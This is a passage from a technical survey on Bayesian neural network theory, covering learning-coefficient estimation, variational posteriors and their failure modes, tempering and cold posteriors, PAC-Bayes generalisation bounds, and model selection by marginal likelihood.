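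Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that replacing a sharply bounded neighbourhood with a Gaussian pull leaves λ unchanged under suitable conditions on γ. The sampler's step size and the strength of the pull also need tuning. If the steps are too small, the sampler does not reach equilibrium and the estimates are too low. Steps that are too large give estimates that are too high or cause numerical failure. If the pull is too strong, the samples reflect the pull instead of the loss.

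### Calibration on deep linear networks

Researchers can test estimates of the learning coefficient at realistic sizes on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value. Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks in each of six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. Their estimates closely followed the theoretical values across the whole range, including at minima found by ordinary training.

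*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out a gap in this test. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the perfect solutions, but Lau and colleagues measured the coefficient at randomly chosen ones, where the true value can be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore constructed solutions whose coefficients they could compute. They did this for the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to 100 million parameters, but for generic solutions the exact calculation becomes too slow beyond about 10,000 parameters.

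They compared five samplers. Each had a step size at which its average error was zero, but many plain Langevin runs diverged at those step sizes. A version that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients (RMSProp) was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Plain Langevin sampling gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate solutions but accurate at generic ones, where RMSProp's were too high. When the step size was too large, RMSProp's failures were obvious, but plain Langevin sampling could give a wrong estimate that looked plausible.

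No theorem explains why any of these samplers work. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so for N > 1 its gradient grows faster than linearly, which violates the assumptions behind the known convergence guarantees. Hitchcock and Hoogland also note that their sampler doesn't bound the weights, whereas the theory assumes a bounded region. Their benchmark is good evidence that the method can recover λ in linear networks with carefully chosen settings, but weaker evidence for transformers, where nobody knows the true λ and so can't use it to choose the settings.

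### Measurements in larger networks

Compression offers an indirect check. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a message that specifies a network, then encodes the data using that network's predictions. Specifying the network more precisely than the data justify wastes bits, and the best tolerance is of order 1/n. They prove that a suitable code exceeds the ideal length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded term. This excess matches the complexity part of the free energy. Here λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

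The proof assumes that some setting of the network's parameters gives the true distribution. To test whether the link holds in practice, Urdshals and colleagues measured λ̂ during the training of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared it with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were generally less compressible. When they compressed the models by storing weights at lower precision, the relation was linear over much of training. The agreement shows that λ̂ tracks a real property of these models, but not that its absolute value is correct.

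Ji and colleagues tested Langevin sampling on Pythia-1B at all 154 published training checkpoints, using a bracket-matching task and the model's 144 components (its attention heads and feed-forward blocks). Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull toward the original weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull. They therefore drew weights directly from a narrow Gaussian and kept only the draws that preserved the predictions.

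Inside that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic. If μᵢ are the curvatures and T is the sampling weight multiplied by the squared width of the Gaussian, the estimate is

½ Σ Tμᵢ/(1 + Tμᵢ).

Each direction with curvature well above 1/T adds about ½ to the sum, and much flatter directions add almost nothing. Ji and colleagues found that the fourth-order correction was typically 0.03% of this sum at T = 10,000. The curvatures had no gap between large and small values, so the sum grew roughly as T^0.6 between T = 10⁴ and T = 10⁶. This is about a 16-fold increase, whereas a true learning coefficient would stay constant over that range.

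The estimates were still informative about what the components do. At the final checkpoint, a related sampling estimate ranked the components in an order similar to the effect of removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

### The finite-size objection

In the forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob (2025) accepts Watanabe's theorem but argues that it rarely describes real networks. The theorem fixes the number of parameters while n goes to infinity. In the worst case, the required n could be exponential in some power of the number of parameters, which is very large in modern networks. Vaintrob concedes that worst-case arguments are often too pessimistic in practice, so the case rests mainly on three further points.

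**Near-singularities.** A singularity must be exact to affect the limit. For the loss w⁴ + 0.001w², the theorem gives λ = ½, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But with far fewer than a million examples, the sampled weights are mostly in the region where w⁴ dominates, and the slope is close to ¼. The singular model w⁴ is therefore useful at these sample sizes, even though it gives the wrong limit. Vaintrob claims that realistic networks seldom have such a clean separation between the singular part of the loss and small corrections. In modular addition, for example, a network may only approximate the ideal solution, and small errors are enough to remove the singularity.

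**Modular addition.** The mean-field theory of grokking as a phase transition also predicts the free energy of a network that learns modular addition. In that theory, each neuron's weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the network's output is accurate because it averages over many neurons. The leading term of the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, which comes from a numerical integral over that distribution and not from the neighbourhood of any one solution. Unlike a learning coefficient, the corresponding coefficient need not be rational. Mean-field theory is an approximation, as Vaintrob acknowledges, but experiments with Langevin training support its predictions.

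**Power-law matrices.** The last example is a product of two narrow matrices that approximates a larger weight matrix. The larger matrix's singular values measure its strength along different directions. In trained models, the i-th largest is roughly proportional to i^(−α) for most i, with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Singular learning theory gives a useful prediction if the small singular values are exactly zero and a gap separates them from the rest. Vaintrob states that setting the small values to zero makes even the power of n in the free energy wrong, but leaves out the derivation.

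A regular model with a million weights gives a simpler example of how this can happen. The weights have unit Gaussian priors, the loss is quadratic with curvatures 1/i² for i from 1 to a million, and λ is 500,000. But the slope of the free energy is only 78 at 10,000 examples and 785 at a million, because the number of directions that the data can resolve grows as √n. The free energy also grows as √n, and follows the logarithmic law only when n is well above 10¹². The steady rise that Ji and colleagues measured in Pythia-1B is also a power law, but with a different exponent, and directly supports Vaintrob's view that such estimates do not level off.

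Defenders of the theory have answered a similar complaint, that it applies only to infinite data. They point out that much of its mathematics concerns the difference between training loss and expected loss at finite n, and that Watanabe's textbooks contain examples in which the effects are visible at ordinary sample sizes. Physicists and statisticians routinely use expansions of this kind without knowing in advance where they become accurate. The defenders argue that only experiments can show this, and in the toy model of superposition the free-energy formula worked well at fairly low n.

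Critics reply that calculation can also settle the question. They expect networks with many more weights than examples to generalise before the terms in λ and log n outweigh the supposedly smaller terms. Success in a toy model with few parameters does not answer this objection, and no defender has yet shown that λ log n accounts for most of the difference in free energy between competing solutions in a large network.

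The measurements do not depend on the outcome, because the average excess loss multiplied by the sampling weight is the slope of a free energy at any sample size, whether or not the slope has reached its limit. Vaintrob therefore praises much of the experimental work and proposes describing its results in terms of free energy and heat capacity, without assuming that singularities cause them. Anyone using λ̂ can test it by repeating the estimate at several sampling weights. If the estimate keeps changing, each value describes the network at only one level of precision, and using it in λ log n to predict a switch at another sample size is unjustified.

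## Fitting an approximate posterior over the weights: guarantees and failures

Singular learning theory describes the exact free energy, but in practice people usually minimise an upper bound on it. They give every weight an independent Gaussian distribution, as Hinton and van Camp did in 1993, and adjust the means and variances by gradient descent. How well this factorised Gaussian posterior resembles the true posterior depends heavily on the prior and the width of the network. As in the previous section, n is the number of training examples.

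### How training works

Each weight has a mean m and a standard deviation s, so the trial distribution has twice as many parameters as the network. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number ξ for each weight and set the weight to m + sξ.
2. Compute the sampled network's loss on a small batch of b examples, and multiply it by n/b to estimate the loss on the whole training set.
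3. Add the divergence of the trial distribution from the prior.
4. Change every m and s along the negative gradient of the total.

The distribution of ξ does not depend on m or s, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient. If the prior variance of each weight is 1, the divergence is ½ Σ (m² + s² − 1 − log s²). Toure and Stephens (2026) use a typical current version of this procedure in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*. They write s as log(1 + e^ρ) to keep it positive, and multiply the divergence by an adjustable factor. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians, for which the divergence has no closed form, so they estimate the divergence by sampling too.

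### What the minimum reveals

Training does not measure the gap between the minimum variational free energy and −log Z, which is the trial distribution's divergence from the posterior.

In Bayesian linear regression, the exact posterior is Gaussian, and the gap between it and an approximation is easy to compute. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the best factorised Gaussian has the same mean as the exact posterior. Its variance for each weight is the variance that weight would have if all the others were known.

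For example, suppose the noise and prior variances are 1, and all 20 training inputs are the same unit vector, with equal entries. The data then constrain only the sum of the weights. At the training input, the exact posterior reduces the variance of the prediction from 1 to 0.048. The factorised Gaussian reduces it to 0.091 with two weights, but only to 0.98 with 1,000. In the larger model, its mean is correct, but it is almost as uncertain as the prior. The free-energy gap is 0.9 with two weights and 8.4 with 1,000.

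Factorised Gaussians underestimate uncertainty in the weights. But Odgers and colleagues prove that, averaged over the training inputs, they never underestimate the variance of a linear model's predictions. The underestimates occur in directions that the training data did not cover. In the two-weight example, the predictive variance for an input perpendicular to the training input is 1 under the exact posterior and 0.091 under the factorised one.

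The symmetries of a neural network widen the gap further. With an odd activation such as erf, permuting the N hidden neurons and flipping the signs of each neuron's input and output weights gives up to N!·2^N equivalent peaks. The excess in the bound, which was log 2 for two well-separated peaks, can reach 183 for 50 neurons and about 6,600 for 1,000. This does not harm the predictions, because every peak represents the same functions, but it can distort a comparison between networks of different widths. The scaling symmetry of ReLU neurons also stretches the posterior along a curve, which independent Gaussians cannot match.

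### Contraction in sparse networks

Despite these gaps, an approximate posterior can still find the right function, provided the prior favours sparse networks. The exact posterior comes first. Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, study how fast it contracts, meaning how quickly its probability gathers around the true function as data accumulate. The target is any function of d inputs with smoothness β (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), observed with Gaussian noise. They prove that the posterior concentrates within a distance of order

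ε_n = n^(−β/(2β+d)) · (log n)^δ, with δ > 1,

where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the training inputs. Apart from the logarithm, no method can achieve a better rate for every function of that smoothness. For β = 2 and d = 4, halving the squared error takes four times as much data. At d = 40 it takes about 2,000 times as much. These figures are for the hardest functions in the class, so they do not show how much a network gains by learning features when the target depends on only one direction.

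The main condition behind the theorem concerns prior volume:

Pr_prior[distance from the truth ≤ ε_n] ≥ exp(−C n ε_n²),

for some constant C. In the bound on P*, a small prior volume ruled out learning. Here a large enough prior volume helps to guarantee it, with a sample size of order −log(prior volume)/ε². The proof also needs a limit on how many distinguishable functions the model contains, and a negligible prior probability for networks outside a manageable set, called a sieve.

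Polson and Ročková satisfy the condition with a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is either exactly zero or uniform between −1 and 1. An approximation theorem guarantees that some sparse network is close to the target. The prior must then give enough probability to networks with the same connections and similar weights. With a million possible connections and 1,000 active ones, requiring the right connections lowers the log probability by about 7,900, and requiring each active weight to be within 0.001 of its target value lowers it by another 6,900. Requiring the same precision of all million weights would lower it by 6.9 million.

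Ordinary networks violate several of the assumptions. Their weights are rarely exactly zero and have no fixed bound, and nobody chooses their depth by the theorem's formula. For 10,000 examples and four inputs, the formula gives 62 layers, and for β = 2 the theorem's limit on the number of active weights is above 600 million. The guarantee therefore concerns very large samples. In a second version of the theorem, the width and sparsity are learned from the data, so the smoothness doesn't have to be known in advance, but the other assumptions remain.

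Dense Gaussian priors are harder to justify. According to *Asymptotic Properties for Bayesian Neural Network in Besov Space* (2022), the posterior under such a prior may fail to converge to the truth. The paper proposes sufficient conditions for convergence in which the prior variance depends on the network's width. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026) is a more recent study of suitable priors.

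### Contraction of the approximation

Chérief-Abdellatif (2019), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning*, proves that a variational approximation can achieve the same rate as the exact posterior. The trial family has the same form as the prior, with a choice of active connections and an independent interval for each active weight. This family must contain a distribution concentrated near the truth whose divergence from the prior is at most of order nε_n². Narrow intervals around the weights of one good sparse network satisfy this condition. The trial distribution can ignore every other equivalent network, because the resulting gap in the free energy is small compared with nε_n².

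The theorem raises the likelihood to a power a below 1, which weakens the influence of the data and removes the need for a sieve. For a network with L layers of width D, S active weights of size at most B, and noise variance σ², the expected squared error is at most

(2/(1 − a)) · [best possible squared error + (1 + σ²/a) r_n],

where

r_n = (S/n) · [L log(BD) + 2 log(BLD) + log(7dL·max(n/S, 1))].

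For a network with ten inputs and 1,000 active weights in five layers of 100 neurons, with B = 2, σ² = 1 and a = ½, the bound is 6.1 at 100,000 examples, even if the network can represent the target exactly. That is too large to be useful for a target of unit size. At ten million examples, the bound is 0.07.

Chérief-Abdellatif also allows for imperfect optimisation. With 10,000 examples and the same a and σ², stopping training at a free energy 100 units above the minimum raises the bound by 0.08. However, we usually cannot verify how far a training run is from the global minimum of a non-convex objective.

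Bai, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, use the ordinary likelihood and do not need to know the right sparsity. Their error bound combines the statistical error, the error of the variational approximation and the error of the best sparse network. The theorem requires the prior probability of each connection to be so low that the expected number of active connections in the whole network under the prior is less than one. The theorem also applies to the exact optimum, whereas in practice they replace the on/off choices with a continuous approximation so that they can train by gradient descent.

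More recent theory covers generalised variational posteriors, which can replace the negative log-likelihood with another loss. In *Early-stopped aggregation*, Ohn, Fan and colleagues (2026) fit variational posteriors to models in order of increasing size and weight each model by the exponential of minus its variational free energy. An earlier version of the method had to fit every model, but this one stops once larger models no longer improve the criterion. They prove that, under mild conditions, it still gives near-optimal contraction without prior knowledge of the right model size. Such theorems justify comparing models by variational free energy if the gaps are small enough, but a low free energy alone cannot confirm that they are.

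### Wide networks that ignore the data

Under the usual dense Gaussian prior, the same method can fail completely. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for networks with an odd activation function and a fixed dataset, the predictions of the best factorised Gaussian converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The exact posterior's predictions converge to those of Gaussian-process regression, which does learn from the data.

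The sign symmetry explains the difference. It gives every hidden neuron's weights mean zero under the exact posterior, so the average prediction comes entirely from correlations between each neuron's input and output weights. A factorised Gaussian has no such correlations, so neuron i contributes the mean of aᵢ times the mean of φ(wᵢ·x). For an odd φ, this product is zero unless the means of aᵢ and wᵢ are both nonzero.

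In a wide network, moving the means of the weights away from the prior adds a lot to the divergence. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, calculate the increase for a linear network with d inputs and N hidden neurons. Producing the average output v·x adds at least √(dN)·|v|, a minimum reached when one neuron produces all of it. If the input and output weights could correlate, spreading the output over many neurons would add only about d|v|²/2, as in a lazy network. For d = 10, N = 1,000 and |v| = 1, the increases are 100 and about 5.

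The possible improvement in fit does not grow with width. The prior is itself a factorised Gaussian, with a variational free energy of nk/2κ, where k is again a random network's expected squared error per example. The best trial distribution has a free energy no higher than this, so its divergence from the prior is at most nk/2κ. Coker and colleagues show that the shift in average output from a fixed divergence shrinks as 1/√N. With one hidden layer, 100 examples, k = 2, κ = 1 and inputs of squared length d, the average output must be below 0.1 once the network has about 890,000 neurons.

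Collapse happens much sooner in practice. Coker and colleagues trained networks on two points with targets −1 and 1. Above about 1,000 neurons, the average prediction was within roughly 0.01 of zero. For the linear network, Zhang and Randrianarisoa find an exact condition, assuming uncorrelated inputs of unit variance. If R is the vector of least-squares coefficients, every weight mean is zero when

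N > n²|R|²/(κ²d).

With n = 100 examples, ten inputs, κ = 1 and |R| = 1, the collapse happens above 1,000 neurons. The wide-network posterior would recover 91% of the least-squares coefficients from the same data. Because the threshold grows as n², more data can prevent the collapse at a given width. For networks with L nonlinear hidden layers, Coker and colleagues prove collapse if the width grows faster than n^(L+1).

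ReLU networks are a partial exception because the average output of a random ReLU neuron is positive. Shifting every output weight slightly in the same direction therefore changes the average prediction while adding only ½ to the KL divergence from the prior, whatever the width. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset that a wide ReLU network can fit in this way. But if the hidden weights stay at their prior, the shift produces only a function of the input's length, which has no overlap with a target such as x₁. On the other datasets they tried, the fit still worsened with width, although not always because the predictions approached the prior.

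The contraction theorems are consistent with this collapse because they use a prior in which the scale of the active weights does not shrink with width. One active path through the network can therefore carry the signal while adding little to the KL term, and the spike at zero turns off the unused neurons.

### Why layer signals can avoid the collapse

Rubin and colleagues use a layer-signal energy that averages exactly over the output weights for each set of hidden signals, and therefore keeps the correlations that a factorised Gaussian discards. They also measure every penalty relative to the lazy baseline and change only a few feature directions, so the divergence does not accumulate over all the weights as a layer widens.

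For a linear target, their specialisation pattern has an energy of order √(Nd), the same scale as the factorised Gaussian's penalty, because both shift the mean weights of a few neurons. But their list also contains the lazy pattern, whose energy is of order d at any width. When the energy of specialisation becomes too high, the estimate switches to a lazy network, which can still learn. If the list contained only specialisation, the estimated sample size would grow with width without limit.

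### Missing uncertainty between clusters

Factorised Gaussians can also fail in narrow networks. If a dataset has two well-separated clusters, a good posterior should be uncertain in the gap between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that a factorised Gaussian over a ReLU network with one hidden layer often cannot express this. Take two inputs p and q on opposite sides of the origin, with the origin on the line between them, and any input r on that line that is closer to the origin than both. Then

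Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q).

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, it can be at most 0.14 in between, however little data there is. This is partly because, for fixed hidden weights, independent output weights make the variance a sum of squared ReLU functions. Such a sum is convex, so it cannot peak between two low values. Correlated output weights would add negative terms that allow a peak. The limit comes from the trial family, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove it.

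In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong and colleagues compared the factorised Gaussian with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate sampling method, using a network of 50 hidden neurons and data in two clusters. With the sampled posterior, predictive uncertainty was much higher between the clusters than near them, and the predictions almost matched those of the wide-network Gaussian process. With the factorised Gaussian, uncertainty was as low between the clusters as at the data. They add that the standard test splits of popular regression benchmarks do not adequately test for this failure, so good benchmark scores are weak evidence against it.

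A wide enough network with two hidden layers and a factorised Gaussian over its weights can approximate any continuous mean and variance. Foong and colleagues found that deeper networks could still miss the uncertainty in the gap between clusters of training data after training. The approximation theorem shows that suitable distributions exist, but minimising the free energy may select a different one.

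### Tempering the likelihood

Practitioners often counter the collapse by raising the likelihood to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. This is equivalent to multiplying the divergence by T or replacing the noise variance κ with κT. The new objective bounds the free energy of a model with less noise, so its values at different temperatures bound the evidence for different models.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa set the temperature to T = τ/N^c, with τ and c constant, to calculate how fast it must fall as a linear network widens. The penalty for a nonzero mean is then T√(dN)|v|, which stays comparable to the gain in fit when T is proportional to 1/√N. The variance comes from all N neurons together, and their equations depend on temperature only through NT, so the variance starts to respond when T is proportional to 1/N. By then the mean has moved past the exact posterior's value to the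 unregularised least-squares prediction.

Their simulation used 40 examples, two inputs and a noise variance of 20. At the test input, the exact wide-network posterior has a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25. The limits for the tempered approximation are as follows.

| Exponent c | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0 | 0.50 (prior) |
| ½, with τ chosen to match the mean | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| ¾ | 2.05 (least squares) | 0.50 |
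| 1, with τ chosen to match the variance | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| 5/4 | 2.05 | 0 |

At 268 million hidden neurons, the fitted values for these schedules were within 0.01 of the limits. No schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance. In this network, making T proportional to 1/N, as earlier work proposed, therefore gives the least-squares mean, which has no protection against fitting noise. Zhang and Randrianarisoa analyse only the global minimum for a linear network with one hidden layer, and leave open the question of nonlinear and deeper networks.

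They suggest a richer trial family in which each neuron's input and output weights can be correlated. For a single input, a short calculation shows that each neuron needs a correlation of order 1/√N and that the total divergence stays finite as the network widens. The average prediction then approaches the exact one without any tempering, but the predictive variance stays at its prior value because the neurons remain independent of one another.

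Other families keep different correlations. Toure and Stephens write each weight matrix as a product of two narrow matrices with factorised Gaussian entries, so weights in the same row or column can vary together. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and rank 15, this reduces the number of means from a million to 30,000. Their networks often predicted better than ones with an ordinary factorised Gaussian. But weights in different layers are still independent, so this family lacks the correlations whose absence causes the collapse in the linear example.

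### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior raises the prior as well as the likelihood to the power 1/T. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* reported that temperatures below 1 often improve predictions, which is surprising, because the ordinary posterior should predict best on average if the model is right. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the same images, makes the likelihood misstate how much independent evidence there is.
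- The likelihood may be wrong in other ways, for instance by assuming noisier labels than those in a carefully curated dataset.
- The Gaussian prior over weights may favour unsuitable functions.
- The approximation to the posterior may be too uncertain about its predictions, and cooling corrects this.

Odgers and colleagues offer the last explanation, without disputing the others. In linear regression, cooling a factorised Gaussian multiplies every variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. In the earlier example with two weights, T = 0.52 gives the exact predictive variance at the training input, but matching it at a perpendicular input requires T = 11. In their experiments, colder posteriors also did better on data like the training set, and warmer ones did better on data unlike it. A cold-posterior effect can therefore arise even when the prior and likelihood are correct.

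*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* sampled its posteriors instead of fitting factorised Gaussians, so this explanation cannot account for its results. Other possible causes include augmentation, the likelihood, the prior and errors in the sampling. Cooling also cannot reverse the collapse in the linear network. It divides both the penalty for a nonzero mean and the gain in fit by T, so the width at which every mean vanishes is the same at every temperature.

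## Does a lower free energy mean a lower test error?

Minimising a variational free energy finds the best distribution in a trial family, but a model with a lower free energy does not necessarily predict better. Researchers use free energies to bound the test error, to predict how it falls with more data, and to choose between models trained on the same data. The theory supports the first two uses much better than the third.

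### A guarantee from the training data

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the test loss of a randomly drawn network using only the training data. Let L be a network's expected loss on a new example and L̂ its average loss on n independent training examples. Fix a prior p before seeing the data, let q be any distribution over networks, and define

F(q) = n·E_q[L̂] + KL(q‖p).

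If every loss lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every q satisfies

E_q[L] ≤ b/(1 − e^(−b)) · [1 − exp(−(F(q) + log(1/δ))/n)].

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, adapt this bound from earlier work by Catoni. They point out that F(q) is the variational free energy when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. The right-hand side increases with F(q), so it is smallest when q is the exact posterior, where F(q) = −log Z. Among models chosen in advance with the same b, the one with the lowest free energy therefore has the best guarantee. This is the strongest argument for using free energy to judge generalisation.

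The proof of a simpler version uses the variational inequality again. For any function φ of the network,

E_q[φ] ≤ KL(q‖p) + log E_p[e^φ].

Let φ = n(L − L̂), where L is the test loss and L̂ is the training loss on n examples. Because the prior p does not depend on the data, L̂ is an average of independent losses with mean L for each network. This limits the average of e^φ over training sets. By Markov's inequality, the probability that E_p[e^φ] exceeds 1/δ times that average is at most δ. Dividing by n gives a bound on the test loss.

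For example, a ten-class classifier that never gives any class a probability below e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, has b = 4. If its average training loss on 10,000 examples is 0.1 and its divergence is 1,000, its free energy is 2,000. At δ = 0.05, its test loss is then at most 0.74, compared with 2.30 for uniform guessing.

This bound does not converge to the true loss. If the training loss stays at 0.1 and the divergence becomes negligible compared with n, the bound only falls to 0.39. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) acknowledges this defect but values the bound for its link to Bayesian inference. Germain and colleagues also give a version that does converge:

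E_q[L] ≤ E_q[L̂] + [KL(q‖p) + log(1/δ) + b²/2]/√n.

In the example this gives 10.2, which is useless because no loss can exceed 4. The distribution that minimises this bound raises the likelihood to the power 1/√n, here 1/100, so it is not the posterior. In a linear regression test with 20 inputs, Germain and colleagues found that the convergent bound gave good guarantees only above about 100,000 examples. A bound they designed for unbounded losses was tighter up to a million examples, but it always exceeds the true loss by at least 0.14.

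### Bounds for large networks

A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the largest possible error. Most early bounds were vacuous for networks with far more weights than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, minimised a PAC-Bayes bound directly and obtained non-vacuous bounds for classifiers with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. Their guarantee covers a network with random noise added to its weights, not the original trained network.

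We also can't infer much about the model evidence from their result. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds typically use a single Gaussian that isn't meant to approximate the posterior.

Later bounds relied on compression, since a network with a short description can have a small divergence from a suitable prior. Lotfi and others used compression to obtain the tightest bounds of 2022 for image classifiers. In 2023 and 2024 they extended the approach to language models, eventually with up to 70 billion weights. The low-rank posteriors of Toure and Stephens also reduce the complexity term of their bound, making it about six times smaller in the earlier example of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

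A tight bound may still fail to explain why a network generalises. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) examined the 2022 compression bounds and found that compression caused a large training error. This error grew with the training set until it was close to the compressed network's test error, while the divergence hardly changed with the size of the training set on both MNIST and the harder CIFAR-10. The bound was therefore tight mainly because it included a large training error that the original network did not have.

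### Predicting a learning curve

In classification, the likelihood can be all or nothing: 1 for a network that labels every training example correctly and 0 for any other. The evidence is then P(S), the probability that a random network fits the training set S. The posterior has no training error, and its divergence from the prior is −log P(S). Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give the resulting bound in a short form:

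test error ≲ −log P(S)/n.

If P(S) = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and n = 10,000, the error is at most about 10%. The full version of a standard PAC-Bayes bound gives 9.6% at δ = 0.05. For a learner that picks two-class labellings uniformly at random, P(S) is 2⁻ⁿ, and the full bound is close to 50%, the error from guessing.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, tested a bound of this kind in more than 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures, five image datasets and a range of training-set sizes. The bound was non-vacuous and reasonably close to the measured error. It followed the changes in error across datasets, architectures (including different ways of pooling image features) and training-set sizes. It also gave estimates of the learning-curve exponents.

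Zhang and Louis used ResNet-50 to compare the evidence bound with measures computed from trained weights. On two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the evidence bound ranked the datasets correctly and reproduced the different slopes of their learning curves. A leading weight-based PAC-Bayes measure gave almost the same values for all three datasets. The path norm, another common measure, rose with label noise at some learning rates and fell at others, although the learning rate hardly affected the test error.

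The evidence bound follows learning curves so well because of an exact property of the free energy. Write F_n = −log Z for the first n examples. Then

F_{n+1} − F_n = −log p(next target | first n examples).

Averaged over new examples, the right-hand side is the test log loss of the posterior's combined prediction. The free energy is therefore the area under the learning curve, and its slope is the test loss. If the loss falls as n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, summing it gives

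F_n/n ≈ (current test loss)/(1 − α).

For α = ½, the free energy per example is twice the current loss. Both fall with the same exponent, so a researcher can estimate the exponent from the evidence without a test set. The constant ratio also shows why Valle-Pérez and Louis could prove that their bound is optimal up to a constant factor for power-law learning curves in large samples.

These experiments used Gaussian processes to estimate P(S), so the predicted curves describe lazy networks. Zhang and Louis accept that the estimate cannot capture feature learning, although wide-network predictions are known to be close to those of trained networks on the datasets they used. For the cubic target, where the lazy threshold is about 250 times the feature-learning threshold, the same estimate would be badly wrong. Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge that their bound also does not account for the effects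 of width and the training algorithm.

P(S) is also the same for any two networks that fit the same training set S. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) discusses adding an "attack set" of deliberately mislabelled examples during training to produce a network that generalises badly. This network still fits S, so P(S) is unchanged, but its test error is much higher. P(S) describes a typical network that fits S, and training with the attack set produces an untypical one.

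### Why the ranking of models can be wrong

A model can have a higher free energy than another and still finish with a lower test loss, if it predicts very badly at first but learns quickly. This is because free energy corresponds to the total area under the learning curve, including the early errors, while the final test loss is the curve's height at its end.

Estimating the mean of a Gaussian with unit variance shows how this happens. Suppose that 100 observations average 0.3, which is also the true mean. Model A has the prior N(0, 0.01) for the mean, and model B has N(0, 10,000). Apart from terms common to both, the free energy is

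½ log(1 + nσ²) + n·(0.3)²/(2(1 + nσ²)),

where σ² is the prior variance. This is 2.6 for A and 6.9 for B, so the evidence favours A by about 74 to 1. But A's posterior mean is 0.15, while B's is 0.30. A's test loss is higher by 0.011 per observation.

B's disadvantage comes almost entirely from the first observation. Before seeing any data, B spreads its predictions over hundreds of units, which adds about 4.6 to its free energy. After one observation its predictions are sensible, but the 4.6 remains in the total. In this example A's free energy stays lower however many observations there are, while the difference in test loss shrinks towards zero.

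Lotfi and colleagues give an example in which the model with the higher evidence lacks terms it needs. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, and compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency one. The larger model fitted the true function much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller one. On average, the larger model predicted better once it was trained on about 50 points, but its evidence remained lower until there were 297.

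The problem was the larger model's prior, which gave every frequency the same variance although the true coefficients were smaller at high frequencies. With a prior that matched the true coefficients, the nine-frequency model had about as much evidence as the small model and predicted as well as it had with the original prior. The evidence correctly measured how well each prior predicted the data, but anyone choosing between trained networks wants to know how well their posteriors will predict new data. In a talk on model choice, Fortuin (2026) argued more generally that simplicity has no practical universal definition and is always relative to a prior or a system of representation.

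This objection applies to comparisons between models with different priors. It does not affect a comparison of two sets of networks within one model, such as the one used to calculate the threshold sample size. In such a comparison, the difference in free energy is by definition the log posterior odds.

### Choosing architectures and hyperparameters

Lotfi and colleagues estimated the evidence for 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to one peak of the posterior using the curvature at that peak. When the prior precision (the inverse of the prior variance) was 100, networks with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. At lower precisions the correlation became negative, even though the precision had little effect on accuracy.

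The Laplace approximation accounts for much of this. For each weight that the data determine well, lowering the prior precision from 100 to 0.001 reduces the Laplace estimate of log evidence by up to ½ log(100,000), or 5.8. With a million such weights, the reduction can reach 5.8 million, so the ranking mostly reflects the number of weights. Lotfi and colleagues reply that their simpler examples use the exact evidence and show the same problem. Those examples show that the ranking can fail in principle, but the experiments with image networks cannot distinguish errors in the approximation from a failure of the evidence itself.

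Choosing the prior precision to maximise the evidence made the correlation positive, and a separate precision for each layer worked better than a single one. But the correlation among the convolutional networks alone was still negative with a single precision. There is no theory for how many prior settings to adjust.

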